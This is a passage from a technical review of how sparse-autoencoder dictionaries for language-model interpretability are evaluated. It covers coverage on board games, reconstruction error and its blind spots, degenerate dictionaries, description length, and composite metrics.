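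### Coverage of chess and Othello boards

Sensitivity and absorption concern individual features or small groups. Coverage is how well a dictionary as a whole detects the concepts a model represents, and measuring it requires a list of those concepts. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, took this list from board games. They used two small language models trained to predict moves from written records of chess or Othello games. The records did not include board positions, but earlier work had shown that probes can read them from the models' activations.

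The list for chess has 768 properties, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, such as "there is a white knight on f3". The list for Othello has 128. Coverage is the F1 of the best feature for each property, averaged over the list *G*:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\ \max_{i,\,t}\ F_1(f_i > t\, f_i^{\max};\ g)$$

Here $f_i^{\max}$ is the highest activation of feature *i*, and *t* is a threshold between 0 and 0.9.

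Board reconstruction, the study's other measure, combines features. For each property, Karvonen and colleagues find every feature with a precision of at least 0.95 on 1,000 training games. They then predict, on 1,000 new games, that the property is present whenever any of these features is active. The score is the F1 of the predicted board, averaged over positions.

| Best result | Chess, coverage | Chess, board reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, board reconstruction |
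|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Together, the SAEs' features gave a fairly complete reconstruction of the board, although individual features were mediocre detectors of most properties. Narrow features could produce this gap. If ten features with perfect precision each detect a different tenth of the positions with a knight on f3, the best of them has an F1 of only 0.18, but their combined prediction is always right. Board reconstruction therefore measures whether a set of precise features captures the information collectively, while coverage measures whether a single feature can detect a property on its own.

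Testing on new games matters for board reconstruction because a feature that fires on just one position in the training games has perfect precision for every piece on that board. It therefore qualifies as a detector of all of them, and its wrong predictions show up only on other games.

Coverage also needs a baseline, because F1 is higher for common properties. If a property is present in a share *c* of positions, a feature that is always active has an F1 of 2*c*/(1 + *c*) for that property. This is 0.02 for a share of 1% but 0.40 for a share of 25%, which helps explain how an SAE on an untrained Othello model could reach a coverage of 0.27.

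SAEs with 8,192 features had higher coverage on this test than those with 4,096, even though the two widths looked equally good on earlier measures of sparsity and reconstruction. Coverage depends only on the best feature for each property, so a wider SAE can gain a few better detectors and score higher while its average feature gets worse. This result is therefore compatible with the fall in sensitivity that Tian and colleagues found.

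Some of the gain from extra features can be due to chance. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched features to labelled attributes of photographs and found that a larger pool of features makes accidental matches more likely. Choosing the best feature on one sample and calculating its F1 on another would remove this advantage. The study also found that groups of features matched bird attributes better than single features. One rare attribute, purple underparts, had no good match, probably because too few training images showed it.

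### Coverage when every concept is known

Even in a board game, researchers have to guess which concepts a model uses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoided this in SynthSAEBench by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known concepts. Each concept has its own direction in a 768-dimensional space, and each activation vector is the sum of the directions of the concepts that are present, about 34 on average. The most common concept has a base frequency of 40%, and the rarest has 0.05%. Two thirds of the concepts belong to hierarchies, in which a specific concept can be present only if its more general parent is. This arrangement encourages absorption, as the proof above shows.

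The SAEs in the benchmark have 4,096 features, deliberately fewer than the number of concepts. The evaluation matches each feature to the concept whose direction is most similar to the feature's decoder direction, then calculates precision, recall and F1 from the true occurrences of that concept. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with a mean F1 of about 0.88. Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision, as it did for the first-letter features.

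Linear probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most common concepts had a mean precision of 0.98, a recall of 0.97 and an F1 of 0.97. These simple detectors identified the concepts almost perfectly, so the SAEs' errors are not due to missing information. The comparison is inexact because the SAEs' features may match a different set of concepts.

The mean F1 is an average over features, so it doesn't measure how many concepts the features cover. With 4,096 features and 16,384 concepts, at least three quarters of the concepts have no feature of their own. If every feature matched a different concept with an F1 of 0.88, and the remaining concepts had no detector and scored 0, the mean over features would be 0.88 but the mean over concepts would be 0.22. Two features can also match the same concept, so the benchmark separately reports the number of different concepts matched divided by the number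 of features.

The published precision and recall figures combine rare and common concepts, so they do not show whether features for rare concepts miss more cases. Because the benchmark records which concepts are present in every sample, researchers could calculate recall by concept frequency. This would distinguish good detectors of rare concepts from narrow detectors of common ones.

### How broadly to draw the concept

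Every measure of recall depends on how broadly the researcher defines the concept. Suppose a feature fires on all complaints about late trains and on nothing else. A critic could say that the feature misses nothing, and that its recall for "complaints" is low only because the researcher imposed that broader category.

Researchers have to choose how broad a feature's concept is, but they can make that choice explicit. In the sensitivity test, the activating examples set the breadth. For a feature that fires only on complaints about late trains, the language model would see 15 such complaints and write ten more, and the sensitivity would be close to 1. Tian and colleagues intend this, since they want to test a feature only on texts that people cannot tell apart from its examples. A low sensitivity is therefore strong evidence of a gap, because it can hardly be blamed on too broad a concept,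 but a very specific feature can still have a high sensitivity.

A fixed list of concepts sets the breadth of the evaluation in advance, but it depends on who writes it. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their list reflects their own knowledge of the games and may leave out concepts the model relies on. A low score could then mean that the model uses different concepts from the researchers. Probes can partly check this, because if a probe can't detect a concept either, the concept may be absent from the model's activations.

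The choice matters most when comparing two SAEs. The sensitivity test uses new texts written for each feature, so if a change in training narrows a feature from complaints in general to complaints about late trains, the texts also narrow to late trains and the score can stay the same. A fixed list avoids this by testing both SAEs on the same concepts. Another solution is to write the texts from the original feature's examples and test both versions of the feature on them. If the original fires on nine of ten varied complaints and the new version on one, the new version has become narrower, regardless of how the concept is labeled.

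## What reconstruction error catches and what it lets through

If a dictionary stops representing something, its reconstruction of the activations gets worse, even if nobody has named what is missing. A test based on a list of concepts can't detect the loss of anything left off the list, so researchers usually report a reconstruction measure alongside their interpretability scores.

### How the guard works

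A dictionary whose features are all silent returns the same constant vector for every input, so its R² is at most 0. Narrow features lower R² too. Suppose concepts occur independently and have directions at right angles, and concept *j* is present on a small share $c_j$ of inputs with strength $m_j$. Its feature fires with the right strength on a share $r_j$ of those inputs, and no other feature fills in for it. The missed cases then add $c_j(1-r_j)m_j^2$ to the average squared error, and

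$$R^2 \approx \frac{\sum_j r_j\, c_j m_j^2}{\sum_j c_j m_j^2}$$

In this simple case, R² is the features' average recall, weighted by how common and how strong their concepts are. If every feature detects only a tenth of its cases, R² is about 0.1.

Reconstruction error does little to protect rare features because it gives them little weight. If an average input contains 50 equally strong concepts, a concept present on 0.1% of inputs accounts for 0.002% of the variance, and R² would hardly change if its feature died. R² also doesn't fall when other features make up for the cases a feature misses, as they do in absorption. R² barely changed in most of the MonoLoss experiments, which is evidence against narrowing across the whole dictionary that other features don't make up for, but not against narrowing in rare features.

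R² also treats all errors of the same size alike, although a small error in one direction may matter more to the model than a large one in another. Substituted-model loss addresses this. Researchers replace the activation vector *a* with the SAE's copy *â* while the language model is running, let the later layers continue from there, and measure the loss on the next token. A common summary is the loss recovered,

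$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when zeros replace the activations. As *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) explains, an SAE that always outputs zero scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%.

High percentages of recovered loss are easy to reach because the baseline, zeroing the layer, does so much damage. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss. Yet when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Gao and colleagues consider this comparison more natural than the percentage.

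Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tracked the SAEBench measures over training and found that none separated different SAEs as clearly and steadily as squared reconstruction error did. But reconstruction error can still favour the wrong dictionary.

### When a few features carry R²

In the dictionary of word pairs described earlier, a small block of dense features reproduced every activation exactly, so R² was perfect even though the other 98% of features were trivial. Something similar happens in real language models. Some produce massive activations, which are enormous values at a few positions of the activation vector on certain tokens. Most of the variance then lies along a single direction, the first principal component.

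Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, split the error into two parts. If a share *w* of the variance lies along this direction, then

$$1 - R^2 = w\,(1 - R^2_{\text{along}}) + (1-w)\,(1 - R^2_{\text{outside}})$$

In the middle layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, *w*, the share of variance along the dominant direction, is about 0.9989, so an SAE that reproduced only that direction would have an R² of 0.9989. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained reached 0.9996 but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Across ten models, between 38 and 106 features, about 1% of the active ones, accounted for most of the reconstruction of the dominant direction.

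This also helps explain how a dictionary whose features are mostly dead can have a fairly good R². *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) reports adequate reconstruction from SAEs with fewer than 1,000 active features, and suggests that most of the variance was in a small part of the activation space.

The size of the problem depends on how researchers prepare the activations. When Delisle and Tan tested one of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs on the original activations, the unexplained share of variance was 10.9 times as large outside the dominant direction as it was overall. The ratio fell to 1.03 when they centred and rescaled each activation vector, as OpenAI had done in training. Reporting R² outside the dominant direction is a simple check for SAEs trained without such rescaling.

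A dictionary can also explain much of the variance while missing most concepts, if it recovers the common ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known concepts in 100 dimensions, with frequencies from about 0.0003% to 6%. All four types of SAE tested had an R² of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts' directions, but the other three types recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common concepts. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of concepts account for about 55% of all occurrences, so they can contribute much of the variance.

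### One active feature per input

A dictionary can also reconstruct well by memorising. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per input could reconstruct perfectly, because it would have a feature for the direction of every possible activation vector. Each feature would fire only on nearly identical activations, so coherence scores could be excellent too. But the dictionary would be, in their words, "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

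A rough calculation shows how far away this theoretical limit is. To leave at most 10% of a vector's squared length unexplained, a single feature must point within about 18 degrees of it. If activations were spread evenly over all directions in *d* dimensions, covering them would take at least $2 \times 10^{(d-1)/2}$ features. For the 768 dimensions of GPT-2, that is more than $10^{383}$. But if nearly all the variance lay in 10 dimensions, the minimum would be about 63,000, an ordinary dictionary size. A milder form of memorising is therefore possible when a few dimensions hold most of the variance. Measuring R² on new inputs detects a dictionary that has only stored its training data, but not one that covers the whole space.

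### Better reconstruction from the wrong features

Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, assuming that lower error at the same L0 means better features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this assumption on artificial activations built from 50 concepts with orthogonal directions in a 100-dimensional space. The most common concept was present on 34.5% of inputs and the rarest on 5%, with random correlations between concepts. Each input contained 11 concepts on average, so the correct L0 was 11.

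Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 features on 15 million samples. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the true concepts exactly. At an L0 of 5, every feature mixed several concepts. They then built an SAE by hand from the 50 true directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE trained at that L0, so anyone choosing between the two by reconstruction error would have rejected the correct one.

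An example with two concepts shows why mixing helps. Let *g* and *c* be their directions, of length 1 and at right angles. A share *b* of inputs contains both concepts, another share *b* contains only *g*, and another contains only *c*. The SAE has two features but can use only one per input, and its constant offset is zero. The true dictionary misses one concept whenever both are present, so its average squared error is *b*. If each feature tilts by an angle θ towards the other concept, the error becomes

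$$2b\sin^2\theta + b\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

The first term is the error the tilt adds on inputs with one concept, and the second is the error that remains on inputs with both. For a small tilt, the second term falls faster than the first rises. The total error is lowest at a tilt of 22.5 degrees, where it is 0.59*b*, or 41% below that of the true dictionary.

In the experiments, which allowed a learned offset, each feature took on a positive component of concepts that tended to occur with its own concept and a negative component of concepts that tended not to occur with it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training that starts from the correct features will move away from them.

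The correct L0 for a real language model is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from how similar the decoder directions are, since mixing features makes the directions more alike. For the layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B that they tested, the estimate was around 200, which was also the L0 at which small sets of features worked best as classifiers. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The method is better at ruling out values that are much too low than at finding an exact optimum.

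An SAE with the right L0 can still reconstruct its inputs well without learning the underlying concepts, because a large dictionary offers many ways to build the same vector. In another of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial datasets, all 3,200 concepts were equally common and the SAEs had the correct L0 of 20. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs had an R² of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the concepts, whereas TopK recovered 99.9%. Even with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest one typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with a given vector, and a well-chosen set of 20 can explain most of that vector. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same weakness in Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active features one at a time. These SAEs used the overlap between concept directions to reconstruct better without learning the concepts.

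Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting values. These had an R² of 0.79 and an automated interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.85 and 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the limit leaves considerable room for learning. A direction that starts at right angles to a target can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to it.

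### Reconstruction from features that pass a test

R² and an average interpretability score can both be high because of different features. To rule this out, researchers could calculate R² from only the features that pass an interpretability test. Let $P(\tau)$ be the set of features with both precision and recall of at least τ for some concept, measured on inputs that played no part in choosing the concept. The reconstruction from these features is

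$$\hat{a}_{P} = b_P + \sum_{i \in P(\tau)} f_i\, d_i$$

where $f_i$ is a feature's activation, $d_i$ its decoder direction, and $b_P$ a constant that makes the average error zero. At τ = 0 every feature passes, so this gives the ordinary R², apart from any gain from the adjusted constant. Plotting R² against τ then shows how much of the reconstruction depends on features of each quality.

This invented dictionary has 5,000 features and an R² of 0.90. The decoder directions in each of its four groups are at right angles to those in the other groups, so the groups' shares of the variance can be added together.

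| Group | Features | Precision | Recall | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Mixed | 480 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Narrow | 4,000 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Good detectors | 500 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

The mean precision is 0.96, so both headline figures look excellent. But as the threshold rises, R² falls quickly:

| Precision and recall of at least | Features that pass | R² from these features |
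|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 980 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 500 | 0.15 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the passing features explain 0.15 of the variance, a sixth of what the whole dictionary explains. Dead features contribute nothing to it, narrow features fail on recall, and dense features count only if they detect something. Researchers can also substitute $\hat{a}_P$ into the model and measure the loss. However, features also fail if their concepts are missing from the list, so a low result does not necessarily mean the features are poor.

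### Why contributions do not simply add up

In a real SAE, decoder directions overlap. Write $u_i = f_i d_i$ for a feature's contribution, measured from its mean. For two features,

$$R^2_{1,2} = R^2_1 + R^2_2 - \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[u_1 \cdot u_2]}{\operatorname{Var}(a)}$$

If both features supply the same part of the vector, the last term is negative, and adding their separate R² values counts that part twice. If their contributions partly cancel, the pair's R² is higher than that sum.

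Large errors in individual features can cancel when the features are added together. Suppose the vector to be explained is *g* multiplied by a strength with a variance of 1. One feature contributes ½*g* + 2*e* and the other ½*g* − 2*e*, both multiplied by the same strength, where *e* is at right angles to *g* and has the same length. Together they reconstruct the vector perfectly, with an R² of 1, but each alone has an R² of −3.25.

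Delisle and Tan found this pattern among the features that rebuild the dominant direction. For each of the 50 features whose removal most increased the model's loss, they removed only the part of its contribution outside that direction. In four models, this produced 88% to 100% of the average loss increase from removing the whole feature. Much of the apparent importance of these features thus came from the way removing them disturbed a balance with other features.

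R² computed from only the passing features can be low, or even negative, because the test has removed features that offset their errors. Refitting the decoder to the passing features solves this, but may also attribute to them variance that failing features used to explain. R² with the original decoder measures what the passing features contribute in the SAE as trained, and R² with the refitted decoder measures how much a linear decoder can recover from their activations. Reporting both would show how far the result depends on overlap between passing and failing features.

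### What interpretable features have explained so far

Few studies measure how much of a model's activations or performance its interpretable features account for. Gao and colleagues proposed a closely related test. Explanations predict the features' activations, and the decoder turns these predictions into a reconstruction for the model to use. For GPT-2, their explanations were short token patterns with wildcards. The result beat a baseline that used only pairs of adjacent tokens, and improved with larger and sparser dictionaries.

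Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, ran this kind of test with explanations in English. For one layer of Pythia 160M, they used a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input. The transcoder had 32,768 features, with 32 active on each token. They used a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each feature's activation from its explanation, then rescaled the predictions so that each feature fired about as often as it really did.

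When predicted activations replaced the real ones for all features, the loss was about the same as with the layer's output set to zero. This loss matched that of a Pythia model trained on 10% to 15% of the data, while the transcoder with its real activations matched one trained on 25%. An SAE on the same layer gave similar results. Without the rescaling, the explanations correctly identified only about 80% of the cases in which a feature was inactive. At that rate, they would wrongly mark about 6,500 features as active on each token, compared with the 32 that really are.

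This is a much harsher test than ordinary automated scoring, in which a few errors on a balanced sample hardly matter. It also tests the explanations and the model that reads them, so the result does not prove that the features themselves are uninterpretable.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared how much reconstruction depends on features that reappear in other training runs and on features that don't. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a similar one, and unstable if at most 5% did. Removing stable features damaged both R² and the model's loss far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Stable features also had higher automated interpretability scores, so interpretable features may account for much of the reconstruction, but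 the researchers did not measure this directly.

Delisle and Tan found the reverse among the most important features. In their GPT-2 SAEs, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run. The results are compatible because Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples from each group, and Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive link between importance and stability across the whole dictionary.

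*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) examines a design that trains one network to describe an activation vector in English and another to rebuild the vector from that description. The share of variance explained therefore measures only what the readable text captures. But a description can identify an activation, for instance by summarising the preceding text, without explaining what the model does with that activation.

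### Charging for both the code and the error

Description length, the number of bits needed to communicate the activations, offers another way to compare dictionaries. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending someone a code for each activation vector, together with the decoder that turns the codes back into vectors. For each active feature, the sender must say which one it is and how strongly it fires, so the code takes at most about

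$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits per token, where *D* is the number of features and *B* the number of bits for each activation. For a GPT-2 SAE with an L0 of 65, 25,000 features and 7 bits per activation, this is 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 original values at 7 bits each takes 5,376.

At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one feature for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues put its description length at 13,993 bits, but this figure comes from multiplying *B* by $\log_2 D$. Adding them, as the formula requires, gives about 2,006 bits. This is still more than the SAE's description length, but by a much smaller margin, and the SAE explains only 93% of the variance. The formula also omits the bits needed to send the decoder itself. These are negligible for an ordinary dictionary and a large dataset, but not for a dictionary with more features than the dataset has inputs.

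To account for reconstruction error as well, one can compare only SAEs with the same error, as Ayonrinde and colleagues do, or add the bits needed to encode the error. If the error is roughly normal and spread evenly over all dimensions, halving its variance saves half a bit per dimension, or 384 bits per token for GPT-2. One more active feature takes about 21.6 bits. Raising R² from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the error variance, so it would justify up to 17 more active features per token. Encoding the error separately for each direction would also keep massive activations from dominating the result, because halving the error variance saves the same half bit in every direction.

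Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with equal reconstruction error. The widest and sparsest SAE had features that resembled whole digits from the dataset, while the densest had features that resembled small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description was in between, and its features looked like pen strokes that many digits share. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the method is hard to use because it requires SAEs with nearly equal errors, and that it cannot choose an L0 for a dictionary of fixed width.

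A short description also doesn't guarantee high recall. Suppose concepts A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. An SAE can learn one feature for each, or three features for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-feature version always has a lower L0. If the concepts are independent and the code records only which features are active, the three-feature version takes slightly more bits per input, 0.954 compared with 0.938. But if the concepts occur together on 5% of inputs, it takes only 0.859 bits. The three-feature version then has the shorter description, although its "only A" feature fires on just half of the inputs that contain A.

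## Which combination of measures rules out the degenerate solutions

A dictionary can score well on any one of these measures and still explain little of what the model represents. Some pairs of measures miss the same flaws, so adding measures does not always help. To find a combination that works, it helps to start with the bad dictionaries and check which measures each one would fail.

### Six bad dictionaries and eight measures

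The comparison in this subsection is this report's own analysis, not a published result. It covers six bad dictionaries, each in a form that is hard to detect:

- Mostly dead: nearly all features never fire. The few survivors are good detectors of strong concepts that carry most of the variance.
- Slivers: each feature fires on 5% of the inputs that contain its concept, and no feature fires on the rest.
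- Word pairs: nearly every feature detects one pair of words, and a small dense block reconstructs everything else.
- Always on: every feature fires on nearly every input, and together the features copy the activation vector.
- One per region: a single feature is active on each input, and each feature covers a small region of activation space.
- Split by context: ten features with nearly the same decoder direction each detect a concept in a different context.

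Coherence, precision and recall are simple averages over live features. Precision and recall are measured against a concept of ordinary breadth, such as "dog" or "colour", rather than a description tailored to the feature's own examples. A feature passes if its precision and recall are both at least 0.8. Redundancy is the share of live features whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of another live feature.

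"Yes" means the measure shows the dictionary is degenerate, and "no" means the dictionary can score well on it. For coverage, the answer depends on whether the list includes the concepts the dictionary fails to detect.

| Measure | Mostly dead | Slivers | Word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | No: the survivors are good | No: near-identical inputs raise it | No: the pairs outvote the block |
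| Precision | No: the survivors rarely err | No: slivers contain no mistakes | No: the pairs outvote the block |
| Recall | No: the survivors miss little | Yes: each feature misses 95% of cases | No: each detector finds its own pair |
| Coverage | If listed: lost concepts have no detector | If listed: no feature finds enough cases | If listed: only word pairs have detectors |
| Full R² | No: the survivors carry the variance | Yes: missed cases stay unexplained | No: the block copies the vector |
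| R² from passing features | No: the survivors pass | Yes: features fail on recall | Yes: the block fails, and the pairs explain little |
| Dead share | Yes: nearly all features are silent | No: every feature fires | No: every feature fires |
| Redundancy | No: the survivors can all differ | No: each concept has its own direction | No: the directions can all differ |

| Measure | Always on | One per region | Split by context |
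|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Yes: it is close to chance | No: inputs in one region are alike | No: inputs in one context are alike |
| Precision | Yes: it is about the concept's frequency | No: inputs in one region share concepts | No: the concept is always present |
| Recall | No: the features miss nothing | Yes: a region holds few of the cases | Yes: a context holds few of the cases |
| Coverage | If listed: every detector makes too many mistakes | If listed: the best detector finds one region | If listed: the best detector finds one context |
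| Full R² | No: the features copy the vector | No: some feature is always close | No: the ten features cover every case |
| R² from passing features | Yes: features fail on precision | Yes: features fail on recall | Yes: features fail on recall |
| Dead share | No: every feature fires | No: every region contains inputs | No: every context occurs |
| Redundancy | No: directions can be at right angles | Yes: neighbours point almost the same way | Yes: the ten share a direction |

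Coverage alone would expose all six degenerate solutions if we had a complete list of the model's concepts. Nobody has such a list for a language model, and a dictionary could detect every concept on an incomplete list while being useless for the rest.

Without a complete list, only the dead share is certain to expose the mostly dead dictionary, and only R² from passing features is certain to expose the word pairs. R² from passing features also exposes the other four degenerate solutions, so these two measures are the smallest set that covers all six.

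The redundancy result for one feature per region follows from how close neighbouring features must be. If at most 10% of each vector's squared length can go unexplained, as before, every vector lies within about 18.4 degrees of some feature. A vector on the border between two regions is that close to both features, so the features are at most 36.9 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. This assumes that activations fill the space continuously. If they form separate clusters, neighbouring features could be further apart.

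### Why the same feature has to pass every test

When each measure is averaged separately, the averages can all be high because of different features. For example, a dictionary might have 1,000 features that each detect a tenth of a concept's cases and fire on 1% of inputs, plus 20,000 word-pair detectors that each fire on 0.001% of inputs. All 21,000 features have perfect precision, but only the word-pair detectors have perfect recall.

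The mean recall is (1,000 × 0.1 + 20,000 × 1)/21,000, or 0.96. Mean precision is 1 under any weighting of the features, and no feature is dead. But the 1,000 features that miss nine tenths of their cases account for 98% of all activations. R² from passing features would be close to zero, because a feature must have high precision, have high recall and contribute to reconstruction to raise it.

Even the two-measure set has gaps. Deleting the dead features lowers the dead share to zero without improving the dictionary. In a model with massive activations, the remaining features may also explain nearly all the variance, because a single feature that detects the few tokens with enormous values could do so on its own. Two additional measures that help are coverage of a list that includes rare concepts and R² outside the dominant direction.

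### Three ways to combine two measures

Researchers who want a single number have to choose how a low value on one measure affects the total. The table compares three rules on invented dictionaries. Its last column instead uses a floor, counting coverage only if coherence is at least 0.7.

| Dictionary | Coherence | Coverage | Arithmetic mean | Product | Harmonic mean | Coverage with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
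| Narrow | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Middling | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | fails |
| Broad but mixed | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.45 | fails |
| Good | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The arithmetic mean gives the narrow and middling dictionaries the same score. A perfect value on one measure guarantees a mean of at least 0.5, even if the other is zero. The harmonic mean of *a* and *b* does not allow this, since

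$$\frac{2ab}{a+b} \le 2\min(a,b)$$

The product is also low when either part is low, but it can rank dictionaries differently from the harmonic mean. In the table, the product ranks the broad but mixed dictionary above the middling one, while the harmonic mean ranks it below.

Rescaling a score, for example by halving every coherence value, can change a ranking by harmonic mean but not a ranking by product. Neither rule corrects for chance. With CLIP as the encoder, features that fire at random have a coherence of about 0.5, so a useless dictionary would still have a coherence factor of about 0.5 in the product unless the researcher first subtracts the chance level.

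### A floor on precision

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) shows how a floor works in practice. It explains a classifier's individual predictions with if-then rules. For a classifier of review sentiment, one rule is that a text containing both "not" and "bad" gets a positive prediction. To test a rule, the method keeps the rule's words, replaces other words at random and checks whether the prediction stays the same.

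A rule's precision is the share of these altered texts on which the prediction stays the same. Its coverage is the share of all altered texts to which the rule applies, whether or not the method kept its words. The search looks for the rule *A* that solves

$$\max_A\ \operatorname{cov}(A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\big(\operatorname{prec}(A) \ge \tau\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

with τ set to 0.95 and δ to 0.05. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a rule matching only the original input is always valid but of little use. Such a rule resembles a feature that fires on a single photograph, and maximising coverage steers the search away from it.

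Coverage in this sense corresponds to how often a feature fires, not to the share of concepts that have a detector. For a single concept, a feature that fires more often at the same precision has higher recall. But maximising firing frequency across concepts would favour common concepts, so the version for SAE features should maximise recall subject to a minimum precision.

A floor on precision does not guarantee broad rules. On three datasets and three classifiers, the rules' average precision was between 93% and 99.7%, but their average coverage ranged from 1.1% to 28.6%. For one prediction near a classifier's decision boundary, the method needed a rule with nine conditions, which would apply to few other cases. Predictions of very rare classes can also require narrow rules.

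Several narrow rules can still be useful together. In data on whether released prisoners were rearrested, one classifier's rules covered 4.8% of cases on average, but ten rules chosen to complement one another together covered about half. Measuring the coverage of a group of features would likewise credit harmless splits, such as separate detectors for capital and lower-case L.

Requiring precision to exceed the floor with high probability also matters for rare features. A feature with a true precision of 0.95 would be right on *n* inputs in a row with probability $0.95^n$, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 59. Ten correct firings out of ten therefore don't establish that a feature's precision exceeds 0.95, and the feature needs to be tested on more inputs rather than given a lower score.

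### Coherence times diversity

Topic models provide a precedent for multiplying. A topic model finds themes in a collection of documents and represents each theme as a list of words with probabilities. Researchers often judge topics by coherence, which is high when a topic's most likely words tend to occur in the same documents. Dieng, Ruiz and Blei (2019), in *Topic Modeling in Embedding Spaces*, average the following quantity over the 45 pairs among a topic's top ten words:

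$$\frac{\ln p_{ij} - \ln p_i - \ln p_j}{-\ln p_{ij}}$$

Here, $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the probabilities of the two words, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that both occur in the same document. The value is 0 if they occur independently and 1 if they only occur together.

A topic model could score well on coherence by repeating one coherent topic. Dieng and colleagues therefore multiply coherence by diversity, the share of unique words among the top 25 words from each topic. If a model's 300 topics were identical, its diversity would be 25/7,500, or about 0.3%.

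"Topic Modeling in Embedding Spaces" compares three models on newspaper articles without removing very common words such as "the", which tend to spread into every topic. The models are latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which is the standard topic model, Δ-NVDM, which is based on a neural network, and the embedded topic model, which the paper introduces.

| Model | Coherence | Diversity | Product |
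|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.0173 |
| Δ-NVDM | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.0187 |
| Embedded topic model | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.0405 |

The embedded topic model's coherence is only slightly higher than Δ-NVDM's, but its product of coherence and diversity is more than twice as high because its topics repeat fewer words.

Diversity corresponds to low redundancy, so this product would be low for a dictionary full of duplicates. It could still be high for one with many different but trivial features, just as varied and coherent topics may leave out most of what the documents are about. Dieng and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted the second half of a document from the first, and plotted the result against topic quality instead of including it in the product. On the newspaper articles, another neural model predicted best but had far worse topics.

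### Composites that researchers have tried

Zhang and Wang use five criteria, four of which follow from the goal of matching features to concepts one to one. Each feature should represent one concept, each concept should have only one feature, every concept should have a feature, and no feature should be unused. The fifth is that few features should be active per input, because people cannot read an explanation with thousands of parts. They measure these criteria with the ranking test, decoder similarity, reconstruction error, firing frequency and L0, respectively.

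None of the five measures tests recall directly, so a split concept can go undetected if its parts point in different enough directions. Suppose each part has the decoder direction *g* + *s*·*e*, where *g* is the direction of the shared concept and *e* is the direction of that part's context. The concept and context directions all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The cosine similarity of two parts is then 1/(1 + *s*²), which falls below the 0.7 cut-off once *s* exceeds about 0.65.

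Zhang and Wang also tested a simpler composite of dead share, sparsity and reconstruction error, which researchers often use during training because it needs no language model. Its rank correlation with ranking-test accuracy was 0.71 for the most dominant quarter of features but 0.36 for all features. Even for the dominant quarter, only one or two of the composite's top ten configurations were also in the top ten by accuracy. The composite may help to discard poor SAEs, but it is a weak guide to the best one. Splitting a concept by context can also improve the composite score, because the extra features reduce the dead share without harming reconstruction or sparsity.

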